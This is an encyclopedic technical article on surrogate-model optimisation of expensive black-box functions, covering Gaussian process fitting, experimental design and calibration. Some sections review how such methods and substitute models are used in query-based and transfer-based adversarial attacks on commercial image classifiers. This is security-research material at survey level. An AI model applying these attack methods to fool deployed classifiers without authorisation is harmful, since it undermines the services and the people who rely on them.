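# Surrogate-model optimisation of black-box functions and its use in testing and attacking machine-learning classifiers

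## Background: functions that can only be queried

Surrogate-model optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best input to a function that is slow or expensive to evaluate and can be studied only by trying inputs and observing the outputs. The user fits an approximate model that is quick to evaluate to the few results collected so far, uses it to choose the next input, and updates it with the new result. Engineers developed these methods for design work with slow computer simulations. Security researchers have since applied them to machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort images, text or files into categories, because an outsider querying a classifier through a web interface faces much the same problem.

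### Two problems with one structure

*Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) gives twenty hours as the running time of a single automotive crash simulation. Nobody can write down a formula that gives the same result faster, so an engineer picks values for, say, six design variables (the thickness of a panel, the position of a beam), starts the program, and the next day gets one number that measures how badly the car performed.

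When a classifier runs on somebody else's computer, a tester can send it a photograph and get back a label such as "dog", perhaps with a score of 0.91. To find out whether a slight change to the photograph would make the classifier answer wrongly, the tester can only send changed photographs and read the answers.

Both people face a black-box function: they can obtain its value at inputs of their choosing, but not its formula or its derivatives. Vu, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2016), in *Surrogate-based methods for black-box optimization*, a survey from operations research (the mathematics of planning and decisions), wrote the task as

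min f(x), for x in D,

where x is a list of d numbers and D is the set of permitted inputs. The function f is the objective. Anyone who wants a maximum can minimise the negative, as in Vu and colleagues' example of placing wells in an oil reservoir to get the most oil out, where a realistic simulation takes several hours. A query is one evaluation of the objective or, with a classifier, one input sent and the answer received. The query budget is the largest number of queries allowed.

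The time available limits how many queries an engineer can make. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, attributed the limit on an attacker's queries to the service's rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion. However, an attacker who holds the model on their own hardware, locked inside an encrypted enclave, can query it as often as they like. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts the budget separately for each input, so an attack on one photograph fails when the queries for that photograph run out.

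### Why gradient descent and grid search fail

Gradient descent, the standard way to minimise a function with a known formula, computes the slope at the current point and takes a step downhill. A black box doesn't provide the slope, but one can estimate it by nudging each of the d inputs in turn and seeing how the value changes, which takes d + 1 evaluations. With six design variables, the engineer would need seven runs, or 140 hours, before taking a single step, and the steps might lead only to the nearest dip rather than the lowest one. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so the same estimate would take more than 150,000 queries. If the classifier returns only a label, this method usually fails, because a tiny nudge almost never changes the label and the estimated slope is then zero.

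Grid search needs no slopes. It tries every combination of a few values per variable, so the number of runs multiplies with each variable added. Ten values for each of six variables make one million combinations, which would take one computer roughly 2,300 years at twenty hours per run. Even two values per variable would require 64 runs, which would take 53 days and provide very little information about the function between the two values.

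Evolutionary algorithms are among the methods between these extremes. They keep a population of candidate inputs and repeatedly vary the better ones. They use only function values and are easy to program, but Vu and colleagues criticise them because they often need many evaluations and generally don't indicate how far the answer is from the optimum.

### The four-step loop

Surrogate-based methods spend computation on deciding where to query, in order to query less. In its simplest form the procedure is a loop:

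1. Evaluate the objective at some first points, spread over the permitted region.
2. Fit a cheap model to all the results so far.
3. Use the model to choose the next point, and evaluate the objective there.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or another stopping rule applies.

For example, suppose the objective has one input between 0 and 10, and the first evaluations, at 0, 5 and 10, return 9, 4 and 19. Exactly one parabola passes through these points, 0.4x² − 3x + 9. Its minimum, about 3.4, is at x = 3.75, so the fourth query goes there. A result of 3.5 would mean the parabola predicted the value fairly well, while a result of 6 would mean that a parabola cannot fit the function and step 2 needs a more flexible model.

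In neither case has the search queried a point between 5 and 10, where there may be a narrow, deeper dip. For Jones and colleagues, the central difficulty was that some queries should go where the model predicts a low value and others where it may be badly wrong. Their algorithm, efficient global optimisation, balances these two aims in a single score. Vu and colleagues likewise saw the rule in step 3 as the main difference between surrogate-based methods.

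The models in step 2 are mostly old and simple. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) lists polynomials, radial basis functions (weighted sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the points already evaluated) and Gaussian processes, which give a standard error with each prediction. Neural networks are also used. Zim and Holeňa built one in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization* (2026), but they described the task as a small-data learning problem, where neural networks lack their usual advantage.

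Such a loop can succeed with few evaluations only if the function has some regularity. Jones and colleagues claimed that their approach often needs fewer evaluations than any competing method because typical engineering functions can be interpolated and extrapolated quite accurately over long distances. They also insisted on testing the model against the data before trusting it. A classifier's output may be less regular than a crash simulation's, and it usually depends on far more inputs. A minute spent fitting a model adds little to a twenty-hour simulation, but a classifier may answer in milliseconds, in which case the loop may not save time even though it reduces the number of queries.

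### What a classifier reveals, and what counts as a failure

A typical classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest-scoring class as its label. Suya and colleagues distinguished three levels of detail in the answer the outsider receives. The fullest answer contains the scores of all classes. A top-k answer, which is common in commercial services, contains only the k highest scores. Google's image-labelling service, for example, uses tens of thousands of labels, and few customers want a score for each. A label-only answer contains no scores, as when a face-recognition tool returns only "match" or "mismatch". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks that rely on scores "score-based" and those that use only the label "decision-based".

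Scores help because they show progress before the label changes. If a small change lowers the score for "dog" from 0.91 to 0.84, the searcher knows the change helped, even though the label is still "dog". *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based ones need thousands. NIST is more optimistic about recent techniques in general and gives a typical figure below 1,000. These numbers depend on the dataset and on how large a change the test permits, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

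An attack that uses more information does not always need fewer queries, either. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) designed an attack for classifiers that return only their top k labels and scores, and used their methods to fool Google's commercial image service. Suya and colleagues later built a stronger attack and compared both with a label-only attack on a classifier that returned its top label and that label's score. With up to 100,000 queries per attack, the new attack clearly beat the older one but mostly did worse than the label-only attack, which ignored the score. They concluded that researchers had neglected the top-k setting, which is probably the most common one in deployed services.

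The search is for an adversarial example: an input changed within set limits so that the classifier gets it wrong. Write the original input as x and the change, or perturbation, as δ. The perturbation limit is then usually a condition of the form

‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than 8. The ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, which allows a large alteration to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly as they were. Either limit rests on the assumption that so small a change leaves the right answer the same. Without it, one could "fool" a dog classifier by sending a picture of a cat.

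An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a wrong label chosen beforehand. *GuidedRay* (2026) treats the most restrictive combination, in which the attacker has a target class, a perturbation limit and a maximum number of queries, and sees only labels. The attacker starts with at least one picture that the classifier already places in the target class. Label-only attacks usually need a starting point like this, because the attacker can't tell which changes bring a picture closer to the target class until a label changes.

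All of this describes black-box access, in which the attacker can query the classifier and knows little or nothing else about it. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal parameters, and can compute exact gradients. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, for instance when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. People responsible for a classifier normally have white-box access to it, and NIST studies white-box attacks because they show how the system performs against the worst possible adversary. A black-box test measures how far an outsider gets on a given budget. Real outsiders may not use optimisation at all. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers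 had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images.

### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" means different things in optimisation and in most of the literature on attacks. Zim and Holeňa use it for a regression model that approximates the objective. *Regression and Kriging metamodels with their experimental designs in simulation* (Kleijnen, 2017) treats "metamodel" and "emulator" as synonyms for this kind of surrogate, and older engineering papers tend to use "response surface". *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) uses "surrogate model" for a second classifier that stands in for the one under attack.

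The regression model predicts one number, the value of the objective, and in an attack it typically covers changes to one particular photograph. It may be fitted to only a few dozen data points, and it is used to choose the next query. The stand-in classifier sorts any photograph into classes, as the real one does. Because the attacker knows the stand-in's internals, they can use exact gradients to make adversarial examples for it without querying the real classifier, and then try them on the real one. This works when the examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides black-box attacks into transfer-based and query-based ones, and traces transfer-based attacks to a 2017 study that trained a stand-in on the target's outputs.

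The two categories can overlap. Suya and colleagues found a class of hybrid attacks that use a stand-in classifier to choose a better starting point or better directions for queries to the real one, and such an attack could well use both kinds of surrogate. From here on, the regression model is a *statistical surrogate*, the stand-in classifier is a *substitute model*, and the classifier under test is the *target*.

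### Origins

The statistical surrogate comes from mining. Danie Krige, a South African engineer, worked on the gold and uranium mines of the Witwatersrand and, according to USGS's *Kriging* (1996), was troubled by how unreliable the reserve estimates were, given the size of the decisions based on them. Blocks that looked rich in the samples turned out poorer on average when mined. Krige corrected for this by moving each block's estimate towards the average of the whole deposit. In the early 1960s the French engineer Georges Matheron generalised the correction, giving each sample its own weight to minimise the expected squared error, and named the method kriging.

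Kriging fills in a map from samples already taken. In 1964 Harold Kushner used a related model to decide where to sample next. He wanted to tune a system with one adjustable parameter, noisy performance measurements, and a performance curve that might have many peaks. His method models the unknown curve as Brownian motion, the path of a randomly drifting particle, and takes each new measurement at the point most likely to improve on the best one so far. That point can lie anywhere in the range, whereas a gradient method moves in small steps from its current point. Bayesian optimization repeatedly fits a probabilistic surrogate to choose the next input. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) traces this approach to Kushner and to work by Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1970s.

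Statisticians came to the problem through computer simulations. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) pointed out that many simulations are deterministic, so repeating a run with the same inputs, the usual remedy for uncertainty in an experiment, provides no new information. They proposed treating the output as if a random process had generated it, which yields a predictor that is quick to compute and an estimate of its error at untried inputs. In operations research, Robert Blanning had introduced the metamodel in the mid-1970s as a quick replacement for slow simulations, and Kleijnen popularised it. In 1998, Jones, who worked in the operations research department of General Motors, and the statisticians Schonlau and Welch used the random-process model for global optimisation.

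Research on fooling classifiers developed separately from research on Bayesian optimisation, with early work on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks from 2013. In 2020, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* combined the two by applying Bayesian optimisation to classifiers that return only a label, on the grounds that it was the leading technique when queries are limited. In 2023, however, Suya and colleagues judged that the best score-based attacks under a fixed perturbation limit used efficient forms of random search, which does not fit a model.

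## Choosing the first points and fitting a Gaussian process

The user chooses the first queries before there is a model to guide them, so there is no reason to favour one part of the permitted region over another. The usual statistical surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is fitted to the results of these queries.

### Spreading the first points

Vu and colleagues set two main requirements for a first design, the set of inputs that the user evaluates at the start. It should be space-filling, with points spread evenly over the permitted region, and non-collapsing, with no two points sharing a value of any variable. Non-collapse matters because some variables may turn out to have no effect. If two crash simulations differ only in such a variable, they return the same number, so the twenty hours spent running the second are wasted.

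A full factorial design divides the range of each variable into equal intervals and puts a point at the centre of every grid cell. The points fill the space very evenly, but many of them collapse onto the same values of each variable. A 3 by 3 grid tests only three values of each variable, so if only one variable matters, six of the nine runs repeat earlier results. The number of points also multiplies with each added variable, as in a grid search.

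A Latin hypercube with n points divides each variable's range into n intervals and uses every interval exactly once. For four points and two variables, this means choosing four cells of a 4 by 4 grid with one in each row and one in each column. The design can have any number of points, and no two points share a value of any variable, but it may fill the space badly. The cells (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4) form a Latin hypercube that leaves two corners of the square empty. The cells (1,2), (2,4), (3,1) and (4,3) fill the square much better, with the closest two points 2.24 cell widths apart, compared with 1.41 on the diagonal.

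A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. Used alone, this criterion can produce a grid. For example, the four points in a square that lie furthest apart are its corners, which give only two values per variable. The common compromise is to consider only Latin hypercubes and look for one with a large smallest distance. There are (n!)^(d−1) of them, about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 21 points and two variables, so users settle for a good one found by repeatedly swapping entries. A minimax design instead minimises the largest distance from any location in the region to its nearest design point. This arguably suits prediction better, but evaluating each candidate design requires a search for the location where that distance is largest.

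Sobol' points need no search because they come from a fixed sequence. After the origin, it begins with (½, ½), (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾), and later points fill the gaps. Vu and colleagues say the sequence fills the space evenly without collapsing. A user who wants more points can continue the sequence, whereas a Latin hypercube's number of points is fixed from the start.

### Ten points per variable

Jones and colleagues started with about ten points per variable, a number they took from experience. For two variables they used 21 points instead of 20, so that neighbouring values lay exactly one twentieth of the range apart. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2008) later gave evidence for the number in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*. They tried different sample sizes on a four-input simulation of how yeast cells respond to a chemical signal, and the prediction error hardly fell beyond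 40 runs, or ten per input.

They then generated artificial functions, 50 for each setting, and found that the number of variables mattered less than the total sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the function responds to all its variables together. With a total sensitivity of 10 or less, ten points per variable gave average errors within 10% of the function's range. At 20 or more, this accuracy was difficult or impossible to reach, and extra points helped little. With 15 variables and a total sensitivity of 20, halving the error would take about eight times as many runs. However, a function was far easier to predict if its sensitivity lay mostly in a few variables. Jones and colleagues had met such a case in an integrated circuit with 36 variables, of which only about five turned out to be important. They used only 120 runs because many of the variables seemed unlikely to matter, and the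 predictions agreed well with the simulated values.

Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, were more critical of the rule. For 20 variables it gives 200 runs, which is too few to fit even a linear model with an effect for each variable and an interaction for each pair, because that model has 211 coefficients. A Gaussian process with 200 points can therefore succeed only if many of the variables act independently or have little effect. Harari and colleagues calculated the sample size from the assumed roughness of the function and the accuracy required, which they set at a typical error of 5% of the function's standard deviation. For the yeast simulation, which is very smooth, about 21 runs plus a handful more would be enough. A rougher function of four variables would need at least 112 runs, and with 40 the typical error would be at least 12.8%.

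So the rule can be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, depending on how rough the function is, which the user does not know beforehand. It is best used as a starting size, to be revised once the fitted model can be checked. For the colour photograph with 150,528 numbers, it would require 1.5 million queries before the search began, so using these methods on images requires searching over far fewer variables than there are pixels.

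### Why the errors are correlated

A deterministic program has no random measurement error. Jones and colleagues pointed out that when an engineer fits a regression formula to the program's first results, any gap between the formula and the data must come from terms missing from the formula, and that these terms are functions of x. If the program's output is continuous, the gap is continuous too. For example, if the formula is 3 units too low for one car design, it will also be about 3 units too low for a design that differs by a tenth of a millimetre. Ordinary regression does not account for this, because it treats the gaps as independent random errors.

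Independence is therefore the wrong assumption, and Jones and colleagues replaced it with errors that are more strongly correlated the closer the inputs are. This turned out to work so well that they could drop the rest of the regression formula and keep only a constant:

y(x) = μ + ε(x).

Here μ is the constant and ε(x) is a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ². The distance between two inputs x and x′ is a weighted sum over the variables,

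h(x, x′) = Σⱼ θⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|^pⱼ,

and the correlation between their errors is

k(x, x′) = exp(−h(x, x′)).

The function k is the kernel. It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The weight θⱼ describes how active variable j is. When θⱼ is large, even a small change in that variable makes the correlation fall sharply. Loeppky and colleagues' total sensitivity is the sum of these weights, with every variable scaled from 0 to 1. The exponent pⱼ, between 1 and 2, describes smoothness, with 2 for very smooth functions. Many authors use a length scale ℓ in place of θ. For p = 2, θ = 1/(2ℓ²), and the correlation at a distance of one length scale is 0.61.

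This model is a Gaussian process because it treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as one draw from a joint normal distribution. Its parameters describe how the function typically behaves, such as how fast it changes in each direction, rather than specifying the function itself as a regression formula does.

### Fitting the parameters

The model has 2d + 2 unknown parameters: μ, σ², and a θ and a p for each variable. Jones and colleagues chose them by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values under which the observed data are most probable. Let **y** be the column of n observed values, **1** a column of n ones, and R the n by n matrix of correlations between the sampled inputs. The likelihood is the density of a joint normal distribution,

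L = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · |R|^(−1/2) · exp[ −(**y** − **1**μ)ᵀ R⁻¹ (**y** − **1**μ) / (2σ²) ],

where |R| is the determinant, R⁻¹ the inverse, and ᵀ turns a column into a row.

The exponential factor is small if nearby inputs have values that differ more than their correlation would lead one to expect. The factor with the determinant grows as the correlations rise, so if two models fit the data equally well, the smoother one has the higher likelihood. For any given θ and p, setting derivatives to zero yields the best values of the other two parameters:

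μ̂ = **1**ᵀR⁻¹**y** / **1**ᵀR⁻¹**1** and σ̂² = (**y** − **1**μ̂)ᵀ R⁻¹ (**y** − **1**μ̂) / n.

Substituting these into L leaves a function of θ and p alone. Its maximum has no closed form, so a numerical optimiser has to search for it.

### The prediction and its standard error

Jones and colleagues derived the function's predicted value at a new input x\* by guessing a value y\*, adding it to the data as if it were a real result, and computing the likelihood of the enlarged data set. The likelihood is low when the guess doesn't fit the function's behaviour elsewhere, so the best prediction is the guess that maximises it.

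Let **r** be the column of correlations between x\* and the n sampled inputs. The enlarged correlation matrix is R with **r** added as an extra column and row and a 1 in the corner. After inverting this matrix in blocks and completing the square, the only part of the exponent that still contains y\* is

−(y\* − ŷ)² / [2σ²(1 − **r**ᵀR⁻¹**r**)],

with

ŷ = μ̂ + **r**ᵀR⁻¹(**y** − **1**μ̂).

As a function of y\*, this is a bell curve centred on ŷ, so ŷ is the prediction. The width of the curve gives the variance, σ²(1 − **r**ᵀR⁻¹**r**). Because μ is itself an estimate, the full formula for the squared standard error has one more term:

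s² = σ² [ 1 − **r**ᵀR⁻¹**r** + (1 − **1**ᵀR⁻¹**r**)² / **1**ᵀR⁻¹**1** ].

At an input the user has already evaluated, **r** is identical to a column of R. The formulas then return the observed value and a standard error of zero, as they should for a program that always gives the same answer for the same input. Far from all the data, **r** is close to zero, so the prediction is close to μ̂ and the standard error is about σ.

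The formula for s² uses only the locations of the points and the parameters, not the observed values. A surprising result therefore does not widen the standard error around it until the user refits the parameters. The formula also treats the fitted parameters as if they were the true ones. Jones and colleagues thought this probably made the standard error slightly too small in small samples, with no serious consequences.

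### A worked example

This example uses one variable, a known mean of zero, σ² = 1 and the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which has a length scale of 1. The function returned 1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 2. The extra term in s² drops out because the mean is known.

1. The correlation between the two sampled inputs is exp(−2) = 0.1353, so R has the rows (1, 0.1353) and (0.1353, 1).
2. Its determinant is 1 − 0.1353² = 0.9817. The inverse R⁻¹ has the rows (1.0187, −0.1379) and (−0.1379, 1.0187).
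3. Multiplying R⁻¹ by the observed values (1, −0.5) gives the weights (1.0876, −0.6472). They are the same for every prediction.
4. For x = 1, which is at distance 1 from both points, **r** = (0.6065, 0.6065). The prediction is 0.6065 × 1.0876 − 0.6065 × 0.6472 = 0.267.
5. For the standard error at x = 1, **r**ᵀR⁻¹**r** = 0.6481, so s² = 0.3519 and s = 0.593.
6. For x = 3, **r** = (0.0111, 0.6065). The prediction is 0.0111 × 1.0876 − 0.6065 × 0.6472 = −0.380. Here **r**ᵀR⁻¹**r** = 0.3730, so s² = 0.6270 and s = 0.792.

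The prediction at x = 1 is close to 0.25, the average of the two observed values. At x = 3, only the point at x = 2 has much influence, and the prediction lies between that point's value of −0.5 and the mean of zero. The standard error is larger at x = 3 because only one observed point is nearby.

Step 4 also shows that the prediction is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each sampled point, as in a radial basis function model. Unlike that model, the Gaussian process fits the width of the bumps to the data.

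### Smoothness, noise and computing time

A kernel with p = 2 describes functions that have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption. The Matérn kernel has a parameter ν that sets the smoothness. With ν = 3/2 the functions have one derivative and look jagged, and with ν = 5/2 they have two. For ν = 5/2 and a distance of t length scales, the correlation is

(1 + √5·t + 5t²/3) · exp(−√5·t).

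For results that contain random noise, the general formula in *Kernel Model Validation* (Graziani and Ngom, 2025) adds the variance of the noise to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it. The prediction then no longer passes exactly through the data. In the example, a noise variance of 0.1 lowers the prediction at x = 0 from 1 to 0.902 and raises the standard error there from zero to 0.301.

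The table shows how these choices affect the prediction at x = 1, with the same two observed values and σ² = 1 throughout.

| Kernel | Prediction at x = 1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2, length scale 1 | 0.267 | 0.593 |
| p = 2, length scale 1, noise variance 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.636 |
| Matérn with ν = 5/2, length scale 1 | 0.230 | 0.720 |
| p = 2, length scale 0.3 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| p = 2, length scale 10 | 0.251 | 0.007 |

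Four of the five predictions are almost the same, but the standard errors range from 0.007 to 1. A length scale of 10 should be ruled out, because a function that changes so slowly would be very unlikely to fall by 1.5 between x = 0 and x = 2. Its likelihood is about 200 billion times lower than that of a length scale of 1. However, the likelihood is 7% higher for a length scale of 0.3 than for 1, so two points are not enough to choose between them, even though only the model with a length scale of 1 gives a useful prediction at x = 1.

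Fitting becomes slow when there are many points. According to Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, factorising the matrix, which in practice replaces computing its inverse explicitly, takes time of order n³, and each prediction's standard error takes time of order n². Doubling the number of points therefore multiplies the fitting time by about eight, and the search for θ repeats the factorisation at every trial value. Fitting the 60 or so points of a crash study takes a moment, but with 100,000 queries to a classifier, the matrix alone would fill 80 gigabytes. One solution is to divide the data among several small Gaussian processes and combine their predictions. According to *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026), the combined model overestimates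 its uncertainty, and a correction can reduce this while keeping the gain in speed.

### Checking the fit

The standard error will steer the search, and Jones and colleagues tested it without spending any more queries. Their test leaves out one observed value at a time, predicts it from the other n − 1, and divides the error by the standard error of that prediction:

(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ) / s₋ᵢ.

If the model is right, this standardised residual behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution and falls between −3 and +3 in 99.7% of cases. A residual outside that range is a warning that the model may be wrong. To save time, they kept the parameters from the full fit, since dropping a single point rarely changes them much. In the two-point example, predicting the value at x = 2 from the one at x = 0 gives 0.135 with a standard error of 0.991, and the residual is −0.64. The other residual is 1.08.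 Both are within the range, but two points give almost no evidence that the model is right.

Leave-one-out testing can make a model look less accurate than it is, because removing a point opens a gap in the design. Loeppky and colleagues saw this in the yeast simulation, where the leave-one-out errors were larger than the errors on 120 new test points. The difference was not substantial, and both measures levelled off at about 40 runs.

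Jones and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to two standard functions of two variables, using the same 21-point Latin hypercube for both. One of them, the Branin function, is smooth and has three equally low minima. They compared contour maps of this function and its fitted model, and found them so similar that, they wrote, some people did not notice the difference. A quadratic surface through the same data missed one of the minima. A thin-plate spline, a weighted sum of fixed bump-like functions, did better than the quadratic but worse than the Gaussian process. The spline improved greatly when they rescaled the variables using the fitted θ values, which suggests that much of the Gaussian process's advantage came from learning how active each variable was.

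The Goldstein–Price function, on which they demonstrated the leave-one-out test, was much harder. Its values run from 3 to about a million, and the leave-one-out predictions were only weakly related to the true values. One standardised residual was around 4, and the others tended to fall as the predicted value rose. Welch (2023), in *Part 2*, a set of lecture slides on the method, compared the pattern to the funnel shape that indicates unequal error sizes in regression. This happens because the model has a single σ² for the whole region, and no single value can suit both a valley where the function is below 100 and an edge where it reaches hundreds of thousands.

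Replacing each value by its logarithm fixed most of this. The order of the values doesn't change, so the minimum stays in the same place, but the range shrinks to about 1 to 14. All 21 residuals then fell within ±3. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the standard errors now reflected how inaccurate they were, which Jones and colleagues considered the important thing. A search can still work despite a poor prediction if the standard error is large enough for the area to remain a candidate for sampling. Jones and colleagues also tried −1/y, and said they would not continue with the method if no transformation passed the test.

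### How a fit goes wrong

Some failures are numerical. If two sampled inputs are very close together, their columns in R are almost identical and the matrix is nearly singular, meaning it almost has no inverse. With a length scale of 1 and two points 0.001 apart, the entries of R⁻¹ are about a million in size, so tiny rounding errors in the data become large errors in the weights. Jones and colleagues ran into this towards the end of a search, when new points cluster around the best one. It also happens if the function is so smooth that all the points are highly correlated. Jones and colleagues discarded the smallest components of the matrix before inverting it. Another common remedy is to add a small noise variance to the diagonal of R, even where there is no noise. In this example, adding 0.0001 reduces the entries of the inverse to about 5,000, but the model no longer reproduces the data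 exactly.

A wrong kernel is harder to notice because the predictions may look fine. Graziani and Ngom generated a jagged function from a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, took noisy samples of it, and fitted a Gaussian process with the very smooth p = 2 kernel. The predictions were fairly close to 80 held-out test points. To check the uncertainty, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which combines all the prediction errors into one number and allows for the correlations between them. It should be around 80 for a correct model, but it was 129. A value that high would occur by chance about once in 2,300 cases.

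They had met this problem in an early version of their own optimiser, which approached the known solution of a test problem and then circled it for many iterations. The new function values were very improbable under the model's predictions because its kernel was too simple. One run took 136 iterations to converge. After they had the program add a term to the kernel whenever the distances were repeatedly abnormal, it took 18. This was a single problem and an unusual optimiser, so the gain may not be as large elsewhere, but it shows that a bad standard error can waste most of a query budget even if the predictions are reasonable.

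### Recent work on calibration

A model is calibrated if its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The ±3 test is a weak check of this. If all the standard errors were a fifth too small, the 95% intervals would contain the true value only 88% of the time. With normal and independent errors, 21 residuals would still all lie within ±3 about 70% of the time.

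A fitted Gaussian process can give prediction intervals that are too narrow or too wide. Pion and Vazquez fitted Gaussian processes with a Matérn kernel by maximum likelihood to six test functions, using 20 random points per variable, and repeated each experiment 100 times. On the Goldstein–Price function, the 95% intervals contained the true value at only 88% of the test inputs. Coverage was between 91% and 95% on four other functions and 100% on the Branin function, where the intervals were too wide. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) also found that intervals often missed the true value far more frequently than they should.

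More data or better parameters may not be enough to calibrate the model. Pion and Vazquez (2024), in *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, tried many random combinations of variance and length scales on 150 points from the Goldstein–Price function, and none was perfectly calibrated. The fitted model also generally became more overconfident as the assumed smoothness increased. Their 2025 paper cites a proof by Hadji and Szabó that, with the p = 2 kernel and a length scale chosen by maximum likelihood, the coverage can shrink to zero for a large class of functions as data accumulate. Jones and colleagues' expectation of a slight underestimate was therefore too optimistic as a general rule, although it may well hold for smooth engineering functions.

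The newer remedies keep the prediction and change only the interval around it. Conformal prediction uses the leave-one-out residuals to set the interval's width. If 95% of the residuals are smaller than 2.6 standard errors in absolute value, the interval extends roughly 2.6 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96. On the Goldstein–Price function, one version raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 88% to 93%, with intervals about 1.6 times as wide on average. Most conformal methods produce only intervals or a stepped distribution, but some common acquisition functions, such as expected improvement, need a smooth distribution. Pion and Vazquez developed a second method that provides one by fitting a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails to the residuals. It also reached 93%, but its intervals were about four times as wide as the originals.

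The guarantee behind conformal prediction assumes that the sampled points and future points come from the same distribution. The guarantee becomes approximate if the user fits the kernel to the same data, as nearly everyone does. A search violates the assumption more seriously, because the acquisition function selects inputs that do not resemble a random sample. A correction learned from the initial points may therefore be least reliable near the minimum, where most later queries fall.

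## Other surrogates, and objectives with noise, constraints or whole-number inputs

In its basic form, a Gaussian process assumes exact results, continuous inputs and a function that returns a value everywhere. Many problems in operations research violate at least one of these assumptions. In the well-placement problem of Vu and colleagues, an engineer chooses how many wells to drill into an oil reservoir, the path of each well, and whether it injects fluid or produces oil. The wells must be a minimum distance apart. A full simulation takes several hours, and a simplified one takes minutes. Vu and colleagues also describe a building-design problem, in which an architect chooses the building's orientation, the size of its windows and the material of each insulation layer. The EnergyPlus program takes up to an hour to estimate a year's energy use for each design. The orientation is continuous,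 the number of wells is a whole number, and the material is a category with no natural order.

### Quadratic surfaces and radial basis functions

A quadratic response surface has a constant, a linear term and a squared term for each variable, and a product term for each pair of variables. With d variables, it has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019, in the survey *Derivative-free optimization methods*), and determining them all takes at least as many evaluations. Four vertical wells with two coordinates each have eight variables, so the surface needs at least 45 simulations, or 135 hours at three hours per run. With more results than coefficients, a least-squares fit also averages out some of the noise. However, a quadratic can have only one valley, which is why it missed one of the Branin function's three minima. It works best in a small region, or where the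 user already knows that the function has a simple shape.

Radial basis functions can follow more complicated shapes. The surrogate is a weighted sum of functions of the distance to each evaluated point, plus a linear part:

s(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ φ(‖x − xᵢ‖) + b·x + a.

A common choice is the cubic, φ(r) = r³. The weights **λ** and the linear coefficients **c** = (b, a) solve the system

Φ**λ** + P**c** = **y** and Pᵀ**λ** = **0**,

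where Φ is the n by n matrix of the values φ(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖), and row i of P contains the coordinates of xᵢ followed by a 1. The first equation makes the surface pass through all n results. There are n + d + 1 unknowns, so the second equation supplies the missing d + 1 conditions. For distinct points, the cubic system has exactly one solution if P has rank d + 1, meaning that the points do not all lie in one plane (or its equivalent in higher dimensions).

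For the one-variable example from the introduction, with values 9, 4 and 19 at 0, 5 and 10, the solution is **λ** = (0.02, −0.04, 0.02), b = 1 and a = −6. The surface has its minimum, about 3.56, at x = 4.08, while the parabola's was at x = 3.75. The next query adds one row and one column to the system, so the surface fits the new value too, even if it is surprising. A parabola usually can't fit all four points.

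A cubic radial basis function has no length scale to estimate, so each update takes one linear solve, whereas a Gaussian process repeats its factorisation for every trial value of its parameters. The basic cubic model provides no standard error, so the search needs another way to decide where to explore. In *MISO*, a framework for problems with whole-number variables, Müller found that a version with a Gaussian process took more than 120 hours of computing time on average, and one with the cubic took 0.2 hours. If 500 building simulations take an hour each, 120 hours adds about a quarter to the total.

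### Local models in a trust region

A trust-region method uses a simple model only near the best point found so far:

1. Fit a quadratic or radial basis function model to evaluated points in or near a ball of radius Δ around the best point.
2. Find the model's minimum within the ball and evaluate the objective there.
3. Divide the actual decrease by the decrease that the model predicted.
4. If the ratio is high, move to the new point and enlarge the ball. If it is low, shrink the ball, unless the model's points are badly spread. In that case, first evaluate another point to improve the model.

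The check in step 4 is needed because the method has no derivatives to use. If all the points lie almost on a line, the model contains no information about the other directions, and shrinking the ball will not help. Larson and colleagues call a model fully linear if its error within the ball is at most a constant times Δ² and the error of its slope is at most a constant times Δ. Both errors then approach zero as the ball shrinks.

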